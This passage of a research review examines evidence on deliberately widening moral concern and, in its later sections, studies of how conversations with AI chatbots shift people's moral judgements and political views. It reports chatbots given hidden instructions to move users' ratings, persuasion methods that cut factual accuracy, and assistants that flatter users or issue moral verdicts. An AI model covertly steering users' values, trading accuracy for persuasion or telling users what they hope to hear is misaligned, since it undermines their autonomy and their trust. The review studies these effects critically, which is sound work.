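The study had no randomised control group, and the researchers admit that the participants may not have changed. Participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear (a demand effect). They may have believed they had changed because they expected to. Or they may have joined when they were feeling unusually heartless and then returned to normal. The first two problems could be severe in PEACH, because the app repeatedly showed users messages about why their goal was worthwhile and then had them report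 whether they were getting closer to it.

*Can personality be deliberately changed?* shows why a trial needs a placebo group as well as a waitlist. In this trial, 3,434 adults either trained a character strength of their choice online for eight weeks, did a placebo activity, or waited. Those who trained showed more of the strength in their current behaviour and experience than the other two groups. But when the researchers measured it as a lasting trait, the placebo group had gained about as much as the training group. People who knew the participants saw no difference between the groups. If the trial had used only a waitlist, the training would have looked much more successful than it was.

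Ana might care only whether a programme worked, not why. But if the people around her couldn't tell that she had changed, perhaps only her description of herself would be different. Olaru and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that friends who have known someone for years may dismiss new behaviour as a passing phase or never see it. Friends can also see change that hasn't happened. PEACH asked users to tell friends or relatives about their goal and to recruit friends and relatives as observers, so some observers probably knew what change to look for.

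Self-selection matters less here than in most research, because nearly all these studies recruited people who wanted to change, and Ana wants to change too. The results are a poor guide to what would happen if an assistant offered the same exercises to users who had never asked for them. They may also overstate how much people who give up easily would change, since PEACH users who finished were slightly more conscientious from the start than those who dropped out.

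It is harder to say whether changing a trait amounts to changing a value. Psyche's *Is improving your personality a moral duty or a category confusion?* argues that traits partly consist of a person's goals and values. It describes an experiment in which people briefly took on new goals, which predicted how conscientious or extraverted their behaviour was. If the argument is right, the evidence about traits is relevant to Ana. But compassion questionnaires usually don't cover who receives the compassion, so Ana could get the highest possible score and still put the chicken at the fringes of her moral circle. A values questionnaire might miss the problem too, because she already accepts the principle. None of these studies measured feelings for particular animals.

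Ana hopes her score on the Moral Expansiveness Scale will rise about as much, in standard deviations, as PEACH users reported their traits did. That makes her hope reasonable, but nobody has shown that concern for chickens changes as easily as sociability does. An assistant could suggest one or two if-then plans and a review every Sunday, and tell her she may notice a change that nobody else can see.

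She could also check for herself by placing the cow, the chicken and the fish on the scale again once a month, without looking at her earlier answers, and writing down what she had eaten that week. She could ask a colleague who often has lunch with her, and who knows nothing about the project, whether she has changed. If she rates chickens higher after three months but never thinks of them in the supermarket, the new rating is weak evidence that she cares more.

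## Which interventions widen moral concern

Psychologists designed most self-change programmes for traits such as sociability. Other researchers have tried to change whom people care about, using compassion exercises, thought experiments, ethics classes, films and doorstep conversations. Ana might respond more than their participants did, because she has asked to change and hardly any of them had.

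### Compassion training

Compassion Focused Therapy treats compassion as a motive that people can strengthen with practice. In an Australian trial with 102 parents, a clinical psychologist taught a version of it in a two-hour seminar that did not cover morality. The parents worked on their posture, tone of voice and breathing, then imagined how they would treat others and themselves if they were deeply compassionate. They took recordings home and had two weeks to practise.

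The researchers randomly assigned 48 parents to the seminar and 54 to a waitlist. After two weeks, the trained group's mean score on the Moral Expansiveness Scale had risen from 55.5 to 61.0, about a third of a standard deviation, while the waitlist group showed no significant rise. Three months after the seminar, the trained group's mean was 74.3.

The three-month figure calls for caution because the researchers had no money to follow up the waitlist group, so nobody knows what untrained parents would have scored by then. The mean also rose more after the two weeks of practice (13 points) than during them (5.5 points), which is odd for a short course. Someone who scores 74 puts about half of the 30 entries, which include terrorists and rose bushes, in the inner circle and the rest in the outer one.

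The trained group's averages for family and friends, 9.54 before the seminar and 11.65 at three months, also exceed 9, the maximum for that category on the usual scoring. The researchers may have counted the rings from 1 to 4 instead of from 0 to 3. If so, every total is 30 points too high and the parents finished close to the American average, but the size of the rise is the same.

At two weeks, the parents' concern had grown most clearly for family and friends and for revered people such as charity workers. It had not reliably grown for animals or foreigners, which would disappoint Ana, who already cares about her family. The researchers suggest that future participants could imagine their compassionate self acting toward particular entries on the scale. Ana could try this with a hen, though nobody has tested the exercise.

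It is also unclear whether compassion caused the change. At two weeks the parents reported acting more compassionately toward themselves, but not toward others. Those whose compassion rose more did not have reliably higher MES scores at three months. The only predictor of those scores was how helpful the parents had found the exercise of imagining a compassionate self, and people who like an exercise may also be more willing to report that it worked.

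A 2018 review of meditation trials gives another reason for doubt. The psychologists Kreplin, Farias and Brazil pooled randomised trials and found that meditation raised compassion only when the comparison group did nothing, as on a waitlist, and when the teacher was also an author of the study. The Australian trial had both features. Kreplin and her colleagues found no effect on prejudice or aggression.

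Few researchers have checked whether compassion training changes what people do. Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, had volunteers meditate for half an hour a day for two weeks. The volunteers pictured the suffering of a loved one, themselves, a stranger and someone they were in conflict with, and wished for each person to be free of it. A comparison group practised reappraisal, or rethinking an upsetting event to make it less upsetting.

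After training in either compassion or reappraisal, participants played a game for real money. They saw one player keep $9 out of $10 and give $1 to another. They could then spend up to $5 of their own money, and the player who had been given $1 received twice what they spent. The people trained in compassion spent $1.14 on average, and those trained in reappraisal spent $0.61.

The compassion group gave more than the reappraisal group, but the analysis included only 30 people. The compassion group gave no more than a separate group with no training, and the reappraisal group gave less than that untrained group. Reappraisal training may therefore have made people less generous, and compassion training may have had no effect.

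Ben should know about this result because reappraisal is an obvious technique for someone who can't sleep after the news. It might ease his dread but also make him give less. Weng and colleagues point out that the finding is preliminary, and their participants practised on stressful events in their own lives, not on events like a famine. Still, an assistant that taught Ben reappraisal could suggest that he first set up a monthly donation, so that his giving wouldn't depend on how upset he felt.

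### Future people and a fixed total

In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tried to widen moral concern in a single sitting. Their three studies had 8,775 participants in total.

In one exercise, participants imagined that they were hiking, that their water bottle fell and shattered on the path, and that they heard a child coming. Would they pick up the pieces? They then read that it makes no difference whether a child gets cut next week or in a hundred years, that future people's lives are worth as much as ours, and that we have a duty to protect them. Finally, they wrote for a few minutes about what they could do for future people.

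The other exercise was a role-play. Participants imagined heading a government committee for future generations, read the same principles, and wrote a short speech.

In the first study, 1,582 Americans could give every being as much concern as they liked. The researchers added people living 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years from now to the MES. Both exercises raised concern for these future people by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The role-play also slightly raised concern for present-day outgroups.

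These effects could be smaller than they look. The comparison group did no exercise, while people in the other groups had just read that caring about the future was their moral responsibility, so some of them may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The role-play group was also about a quarter smaller than the others, probably because more people quit before writing the speech, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject. Everyone answered immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the concern lasted.

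In the second study, 1,588 other Americans had to divide exactly 100 points of moral concern. The table shows the averages, and the last row is what remained after subtracting the other three.

| Who received the points | No exercise | Role-play | Thought experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
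| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Future generations, plus a few points for objects such as rocks | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10.7 |

Any points that future generations gained had to come from other groups. Participants took them from family, friends and acquaintances, and gave strangers and animals at least as many as before. The researchers repeated the thought experiment with about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom and found the same pattern with smaller effects. Future generations gained 1 point, and the people closest to the participants lost about 2. The gain for future generations was statistically significant in three of the five countries.

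This matters to anyone who asks to care more. Like Ben, Ana has limited time, so if she spends her Saturdays at the sanctuary, somebody may see less of her. In these experiments, the people who lost out were those closest to the participant.

Law and colleagues suggest that participants saw strangers and nature, like future people, as vulnerable, and so were reluctant to take anything from them. A simpler explanation is that the people closest to participants had two thirds of the points to begin with. The role-play reduced their allocation by 4.5 points, or about 7 per cent, a loss few families would notice.

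The task also left out the participant as a possible source of points. Ana could make time for hens by watching less television, without taking anything from anyone else. An assistant could ask her early on where the time and money will come from. If she says from her visits to her sister, she might want to reconsider, or at least talk to her sister.

This research doesn't show what Ben would gain by caring less about strangers. The researchers widened participants' moral concern and looked at what the people close to them lost. They didn't test whether people who come to care less about strangers then care more about their own children.

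### Arguments, films and lunch

The primatologist Jane Goodall has said she became a vegetarian after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Stories like hers are common, but they come from people the argument moved.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested an argument against eating meat on students who had signed up for a philosophy course. Singer and Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had earlier found that philosophy professors condemned meat-eating far more often than other professors but reported eating about as much meat.

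The study used 1,143 students at the University of California, Riverside. Some read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film with footage from farms. The others did the same with an article and film about giving to charity. About a week later, the researchers sent a questionnaire.

| Statement | Agreed after the meat class | Agreed after the charity class |
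|---|---|---|
| Eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| I should feel guilty if I eat it | 37% | 25% |
| I plan to choose other food when I can | 42% | 37% |

The class affected the students' moral judgements more than their plans. The researchers also obtained receipts for 495 students who paid with a campus card. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group, contrary to what Schwitzgebel had expected.

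A second measure of behaviour produced a different result. The students also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only 373 used it, and about 10 per cent of those in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. With so few people, the study could have missed an effect of up to about six percentage points.

The class had other weaknesses as a test of argument. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's. The charity class may have backfired. Students who had read that spending on luxuries is wrong when the money could save a life were less inclined to plan to avoid luxuries than students who had read about meat.

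Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with assistants with a mixture of diets. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51 to 42 per cent, but didn't change in a comparison group of students who hadn't taken the class. Half the students also watched a film with farm footage in class, which made no detectable difference to their opinions, though it may have affected their purchases. The receipts came from only 113 of the students, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the class.

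It is uncertain how long such effects last. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat-buying showed no sign of rising again in the original study's two months of data. The pandemic stopped the researchers from following the later students for longer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, in which students heard about meat's effects on the climate and on health. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. A later study by Jalil's team, however, found a drop of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years.

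A film on its own seems to do less. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute documentary about the harm that meat does to animals, health and the environment. Immediately afterwards, viewers were far more likely than a comparison group to say they would eat less meat. In another experiment, the researchers surveyed viewers 12 days later and presented the survey as a different study, so that viewers wouldn't feel they had to give the expected answer. Viewers were eating about as much meat as people who had watched a motivational speech. The value they placed on animals hadn't changed either.

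Mathur and colleagues then added a pledge, goal-setting exercises and a reminder email, and recruited people who were interested in nutrition research. Viewers still didn't report eating less. Setting goals and making plans has helped people who wanted to change a trait, but these viewers had volunteered for research and had not asked to change their diet.

*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with longer videos. In Edinburgh, 73 per cent of those who watched a video on farming and the environment used a food voucher for a meatless meal, compared with 29 per cent of those who watched one on renewable energy. But this study had only 39 participants and measured one meal each. In a second study, at Cambridge, about 20 per cent of the students who saw a video on farming chose a vegan dinner,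 compared with none of the 20 in the control group. The researchers assigned videos to whole colleges, so the groups may have differed from the start. The organisation that made the farming videos paid for the research.

The broadest evidence is a pooled analysis of 41 studies, summarised in the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab's *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*. The researchers included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. The interventions reduced meat consumption by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. If weekly meat meals had a standard deviation of five, that would be about one fewer meat meal every three weeks. Studies that narrowly missed the criteria had an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which suggests that weaker methods inflate the results.

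Effects on red and processed meat were larger, at 0.25, but this could be bad news for Ana. Someone who replaces beef with chicken may cause more animals to suffer, because it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

Neither what people say nor what they eat is a reliable measure of moral concern. Mathur's viewers said they would eat less meat but didn't. Jalil's students ate less meat after a talk about climate and health, but they could have done so without caring about animals. When Ana checks her ratings and meals each month, she should also ask herself why she avoided meat when she did.

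The classes may have shown a larger effect than the documentary because students discussed the argument, because their teachers influenced them, or because receipts record changes that surveys miss. Nobody has separated these explanations. An assistant can discuss an article with Ana as easily as it can recommend a film, and the discussion seems more likely to work.

### Conversation on the doorstep

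In deep canvassing, the voter does most of the talking. A canvasser knocks on a door, asks what the voter thinks about some group, and listens without judging the answer. The canvasser then tells a story about someone affected by the issue and asks about a time when the voter was treated unfairly or needed help. Canvassers hope that voters will connect that memory with what the group goes through and draw their own conclusion.

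The journal *Science* retracted a famous study of the method after the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped show that its data were unreliable. They then tested the method themselves on 501 voters in Miami, some of whom talked about transgender people and others about recycling. A conversation of about ten minutes about transgender people reduced prejudice against them by more than prejudice against gay people fell in the United States between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still present three months later.

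Their later experiments were larger and found much smaller effects. They measured attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants and transgender people among 6,869 voters in seven places. In one experiment, canvassers who used arguments alone had no effect. When they also exchanged stories without judging, exclusionary attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. The other two experiments found effects of 0.08 and 0.04. An average of 0.08 could mean that eight people in a hundred moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change.

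These effects were small but lasted for months after a single conversation that participants had not asked for. The effects were on prejudice and support for policies, so they don't show that anyone treated an immigrant better. It is also unclear whether the method would increase concern for chickens, because it may work partly by helping people recognise another person's experience as like their own.

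An assistant could listen and ask questions in the same way. It could ask Ana whether she has ever looked after an animal, and what she noticed about it. It has no childhood pet to describe in return, and inventing one would deceive her. But it could pass on a true story from someone who keeps hens and tell her whose story it is.

### Is a wider circle a more mature one?

Many people assume that children care first about their families and learn to include strangers as they grow up. Some psychologists attribute this change to children's growing ability to reason. If they are right, Ana is completing a process that began in childhood, and Ben wants to reverse it.

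Marshall and colleagues bring together evidence that the moral circle narrows with age in some respects. Asked to choose whom to save, American children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults saved one person over a hundred dogs. Children valued pigs slightly less than dogs but still tended to save ten pigs over one person. On a version of the MES for children, four-year-olds put more animals and fewer people at the centre than ten-year-olds did. Younger children were also more likely than older children and adults to think that a bystander must help someone far away.

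As children grow up, their views on who must help others change differently in different countries. Older children in India and Japan mostly still thought that friends and strangers had to help a child in need, unlike those in Germany and the United States. In Uganda, older children were more likely to think so than younger ones.

Moral concern may narrow with age because adults tell small children to be kind to everyone and later teach them who counts for less. Or small children may not yet understand that helping takes time and money. A five-year-old who thinks everybody must help everybody has never had to divide a fixed 100 points among recipients. If the second explanation is right, older children have learned that time and money are limited, even if they have also picked up prejudices.

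The evidence is limited to what children say people should do, and studies of what children do have conflicting results. In some, older children give more stickers to strangers than younger ones do. Most of the research also comes from rich Western countries.

Even so, an assistant has no good grounds for telling Ana that caring about chickens is part of growing up, or for telling Ben that it is childish to worry about strangers. It could ask Ana what she thought about eating animals when she was six. She may find that she is trying to recover a concern she once had, which could make the project feel less strange but wouldn't settle whether the concern was right.

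### The methods compared

The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations (SD) where the researchers reported them or their figures allow a rough estimate. The sizes are not directly comparable, because it is easier to change someone's questionnaire score than what they buy.

| Method | What researchers measured | Size of effect | How long it lasted | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
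| Two-hour compassion seminar with home practice | MES total | 5.5 points, about 0.3 SD | Two weeks; the larger rise at three months had no control group | Not measured |
| Two weeks of compassion meditation (Weng and colleagues) | Money given to a short-changed player | $1.14, against $0.61 after reappraisal training | Measured once, after training | Unclear; untrained people gave about as much |
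| Thought experiment about future people (Law and colleagues) | Concern for future generations | 0.25 SD with unlimited concern; 0.11 to 0.16 SD with a fixed total | Measured at once | Not measured |
| Role-play about future people (Law and colleagues) | Concern for future generations | 0.24 SD with unlimited concern; 0.22 SD with a fixed total | Measured at once | Not measured |
| Meat-ethics class (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | Share of larger campus purchases containing meat | Down from 52% to 45%; from 51% to 42% in the repeat | At least several weeks | Yes on receipts, no on vouchers |
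| Short documentary (Mathur and colleagues) | Reported meat-eating and value placed on animals | None detected | Checked after 12 days | No |
| All rigorous meat-reduction trials (Humane and Sustainable Food Lab) | Consumption of meat and animal products | 0.07 SD | Varied; at least a day | Slightly |
| Deep canvassing | Prejudice and views on policy | 0.04 to 0.08 SD in the larger experiments | At least three to four months | Not shown |

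## How conversations with AI change moral judgement

An assistant could recommend a film, a sanctuary or an exercise to Ana, but mostly it would talk with her. Researchers have begun to measure how such conversations affect people's moral judgements. Their participants hadn't asked to change, but the results give some idea of whether an assistant could help her, and of how easily it could change her views in ways she didn't ask for.

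### Five minutes with a hidden aim

Teng and colleagues' *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each one was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each pair of ratings, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same behaviour again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight once more.

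In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot was told to make the participant more lenient, for example by bringing up the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it was told to make the participant stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm and other people affected. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was chosen at random. The chatbot mainly used questions and comparisons. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

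| Average rating of immorality | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Push towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The effect on punishment was weaker and less consistent. People who came to think worse of the manager did not reliably want him punished more.

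These results are hard to interpret because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way even without persuasion. Someone who gives a case 8 in a bad mood may give it 7 on an ordinary day, and someone who gives another case 2 may later give it 3. Both changes would count as successes after a conversation with the persuasive chatbot, but after a conversation about cats and dogs they would cancel out and the average would look stable.

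Teng and colleagues checked for drift by separating the high and low first ratings in the unrelated rounds. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. The two-week effect is less secure. The researchers tested it by comparing the second rating with the third, but they needed to compare the first with the third. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings in the unrelated rounds fell significantly without any push, so some of the leniency people showed two weeks later would probably have appeared anyway.

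The unrelated conversations are also a weak comparison because they gave people no reason to think about the case again. Considering for five minutes why a manager might favour a relative could soften a judgement even without any persuasion from the chatbot. A comparison with neutral conversations about the same case would have separated the effect of persuasion from the effect of discussion.

The study concludes that participants were unaware of the influence, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they had noticed it. The researchers inferred it because participants found both kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can find a chatbot likeable and convincing and still know that it is trying to influence them.

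Some of the effect sizes in the study are also wrong. For the overall effect straight after the conversation, it gives a Cohen's d of 0.181 alongside a t value of 3.514 from 51 people. When researchers compare the same people under two conditions, d is usually the t value divided by the square root of the number of people:

d = 3.514 / √51 = 0.49

That is a medium effect, not a small one. The figures for the push towards strictness have the opposite fault. The study gives 1.576 straight after the conversation and 2.269 two weeks later, and concludes that the effect grew. But these numbers seem to be the standard deviations of the changes. If so, the effect sizes are

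straight after: 1.25 / 1.576 = 0.79

two weeks later: 1.48 / 2.269 = 0.65

The lower figures also fit the study's significance tests. The effect was still large for such a short conversation, but there is no good evidence that it grew.

A chatbot can probably change a moral rating in five minutes, at least for a while. The researchers chose cases that most people found moderately wrong, so ratings had room to move in either direction. An opinion about one manager is also much narrower than a value, and the questions about the eight cases did not cover whom participants cared about.

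### Arguing from rules or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a value. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being.

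In the first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more.

A person's answer to a single dilemma doesn't reveal their reasoning. Someone who refuses to torture a prisoner may be following a rule, or may expect torture to achieve nothing. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to separate these two reasons. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so someone following rules would reject it and someone weighing consequences would accept it. In the other ten, a similar act would achieve too little to justify the harm, so both would reject it.

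The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harm on principle with probability D. The share of harmful acts they reject should then be

where rules and consequences conflict: I = (1 − U) × D

where they agree: C = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the person's consequence score, and the first line then gives their rule score:

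U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas where rules and consequences agree, and in 6 of the 10 where they conflict. Her consequence score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her rule score is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.86. If she later rejects the harm in only 3 of the 10 conflicting cases, her consequence score doubles to 0.6, but her rule score falls only to 0.75. Judging by a simple count of her answers, she would seem to have given up her rules, when she had mostly started to weigh consequences more. The rule score can't be calculated for anyone whose answers are entirely utilitarian, because the formula then divides by zero, so the researchers had to exclude a few such people.

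The next table gives the average scores, which the researchers put on a common scale with a standard deviation of about 1.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

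Each chatbot raised the matching score by more than 0.8 and had no significant effect on the other score. Two weeks later, people had kept about 72 per cent of the shift towards rules and 81 per cent of the shift towards consequences.

This is better evidence than the Hong Kong experiment because the two groups started in nearly the same place and moved apart, which drift towards the middle can't explain. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered the answers they had reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas would have shown whether they had taken on the principle.

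The second study came closer to testing this. It had 274 American participants, including a group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, such as freedom to choose abortion, mandatory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores were less favourable to almost all the policies, whether these usually appeal to the left or the right. The researchers think this is because people who worry most about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. Higher consequence scores had no such effect, perhaps because people who judge policies by their results can still expect different results.

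The policy finding is weaker than it sounds because it is an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on the rule score by the association between rule scores and policy views. For abortion, this came to about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not people's rule scores, and someone with a high rule score may oppose abortion for another reason, such as religion.

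Still, an assistant could affect more of Ana's views than she asked it to. If it always argued about chickens in terms of how much suffering each choice prevents, she might start to think that way about her family or politics. It could tell her what kind of argument it was using and sometimes offer a different kind, such as one about what people owe to animals in their care.

### A conversation about meat

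The experiment closest to Ana's case is a small one, reported in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025). It compared the views of 101 people before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT. Afterwards, they were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural, but they still found it as normal and as nice as before.

This pattern makes sense. Whether people need meat is partly a question of fact, and a chatbot can supply facts about nutrition. Whether meat is normal depends on what other people eat, and whether it is nice depends on taste. Neither changes during a conversation. A discussion of protein probably wouldn't change how much Ana enjoys roast chicken.

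The study compared people only with their earlier selves, so some may just have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It measured attitudes and beliefs, which may not predict behaviour. Viewers in Mathur's documentary trial said they would eat less meat but then didn't.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

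A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. Several changes to the models made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply from at least 12 candidates by its predicted effect (openly available models) | 2.3 |
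| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, since many people worry that AI systems will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more. Telling the model to use deep canvassing, the method that worked on voters' doorsteps, persuaded people less than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. One possible reason is that a chatbot, unlike a canvasser, has no life experiences of its own to talk about. Another is that deep canvassing was designed to reduce prejudice, and many of the 707 issues didn't involve prejudice.

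The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive methods shifted people's views by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

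But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. An assistant that checked its facts might therefore be almost as persuasive to Ana.

Choosing replies by their predicted effect is similar to tuning messages to raise Ana's total on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. In the openly available models, this method lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. The loss was small, but these models chose from only about a dozen replies at a time.

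These findings apply only partly to Ana. The participants gave opinions on single political statements, and such opinions are easier to change than lasting indifference. The models were the best of early 2025 or older, and larger models tended to persuade better, so current assistants may be more persuasive. But Ana mostly lacks a feeling, and the experiments didn't test whether more facts would produce one.

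### Accepting the advice or the reasons

Being persuaded by a chatbot's reasons is different from taking its word. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) points out that it would be odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Someone who believes it only on that basis hasn't understood why eating meat would be wrong, and may not know what to think about other cases.

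Three studies examined everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. In the first, all participants read advice written by an AI model, but some believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet the advice persuaded both groups equally. In the second, participants first interacted with a real AI model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of this early advice did not affect how persuasive the model's later advice was.

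In the third study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons, or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while absurd reasons may have persuaded them less. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one answer at a time, as long as it seems good enough.

In the political experiments, by contrast, more information meant more persuasion, perhaps because the questions were different. Most people already know the reasons for picking up litter or offering a partner the last slice of pizza, so hearing them again adds little. They know much less about government policy. Ana is in between, since she knows that suffering is bad but may not know how a broiler chicken lives.

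This result suggests that even an assistant that gives Ana only good arguments should not assume that those arguments persuaded her. She may have accepted the conclusion because it sounded sensible. A few days later, the assistant could ask her to explain the argument in her own words or to say what would count against it. If she can do neither, she has probably just adopted the assistant's conclusion, which is unlikely to give her the concern she wants.

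### Moral advice in ordinary use

Experiments show what a model can do when researchers tell it to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens without that instruction, by analysing about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe falsehoods, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values.

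AI models classified the conversations, and no human read them. A small model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each of these on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a check on 50 conversations, the larger model's rating matched the human rating about 74 per cent of the time and was within one step of it 96 per cent of the time. These rates are approximate because the sample was small.

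The value-judgement scale is the most relevant to Ana. The last column applies it to her.

| Rating | What happens | What it might look like for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user work out what they think | It asks what bothered her about the footage |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for its opinion but keeps the final say | She asks whether ordering chicken last night was wrong |
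| Moderate | The user regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong | She asks after most meals whether she is a good person |
| Severe | The user hands over moral judgement | She trusts its judgement above her own and asks what her values should be |

Learning about morality from an assistant doesn't count as distortion on this scale. The rating should still be none if a user asks for several points of view, practises a difficult conversation, or reasons their way to a new position. The rating rises when the user hands the judgement over to the assistant, especially if this happens often or concerns something important.

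About 7,900 conversations, or 0.5 per cent, were rated moderate or severe for value judgements. Fewer than one in a thousand were rated severe. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the 0.5 per cent rate, about half a million of them would be rated moderate or severe, though other assistants and their users may differ. Most of the judgements were about people in the user's life, and the assistant would call a partner "toxic" or tell the user to leave. Nearly all these users had asked for a verdict, and few argued with it.

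These figures measure a risk. The researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had clearly gone against their own values, but they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation. A user whose values had really changed might see nothing wrong and so not mention it.

The scale also fits Ana's request badly. It defines distortion as movement away from a person's authentic values, and Ana wants new ones. It exempts help with goals the user has already chosen, so an assistant could change her values a great deal and still be rated "none". Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their values for themselves. This suits someone who is trying to find out what she cares about, but it offers little guidance on how to help someone who has looked and found that she doesn't care.

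Users seem to like having an assistant judge for them. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those rated moderate or severe got more approval than average. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes another study, led by the computer scientist Myra Cheng, in which chatbots tended to side with people seeking personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. If Ben asks whether he owes anything to people in a distant war, an agreeable assistant may tell him what he hopes to hear.

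### Who asks AI for moral guidance

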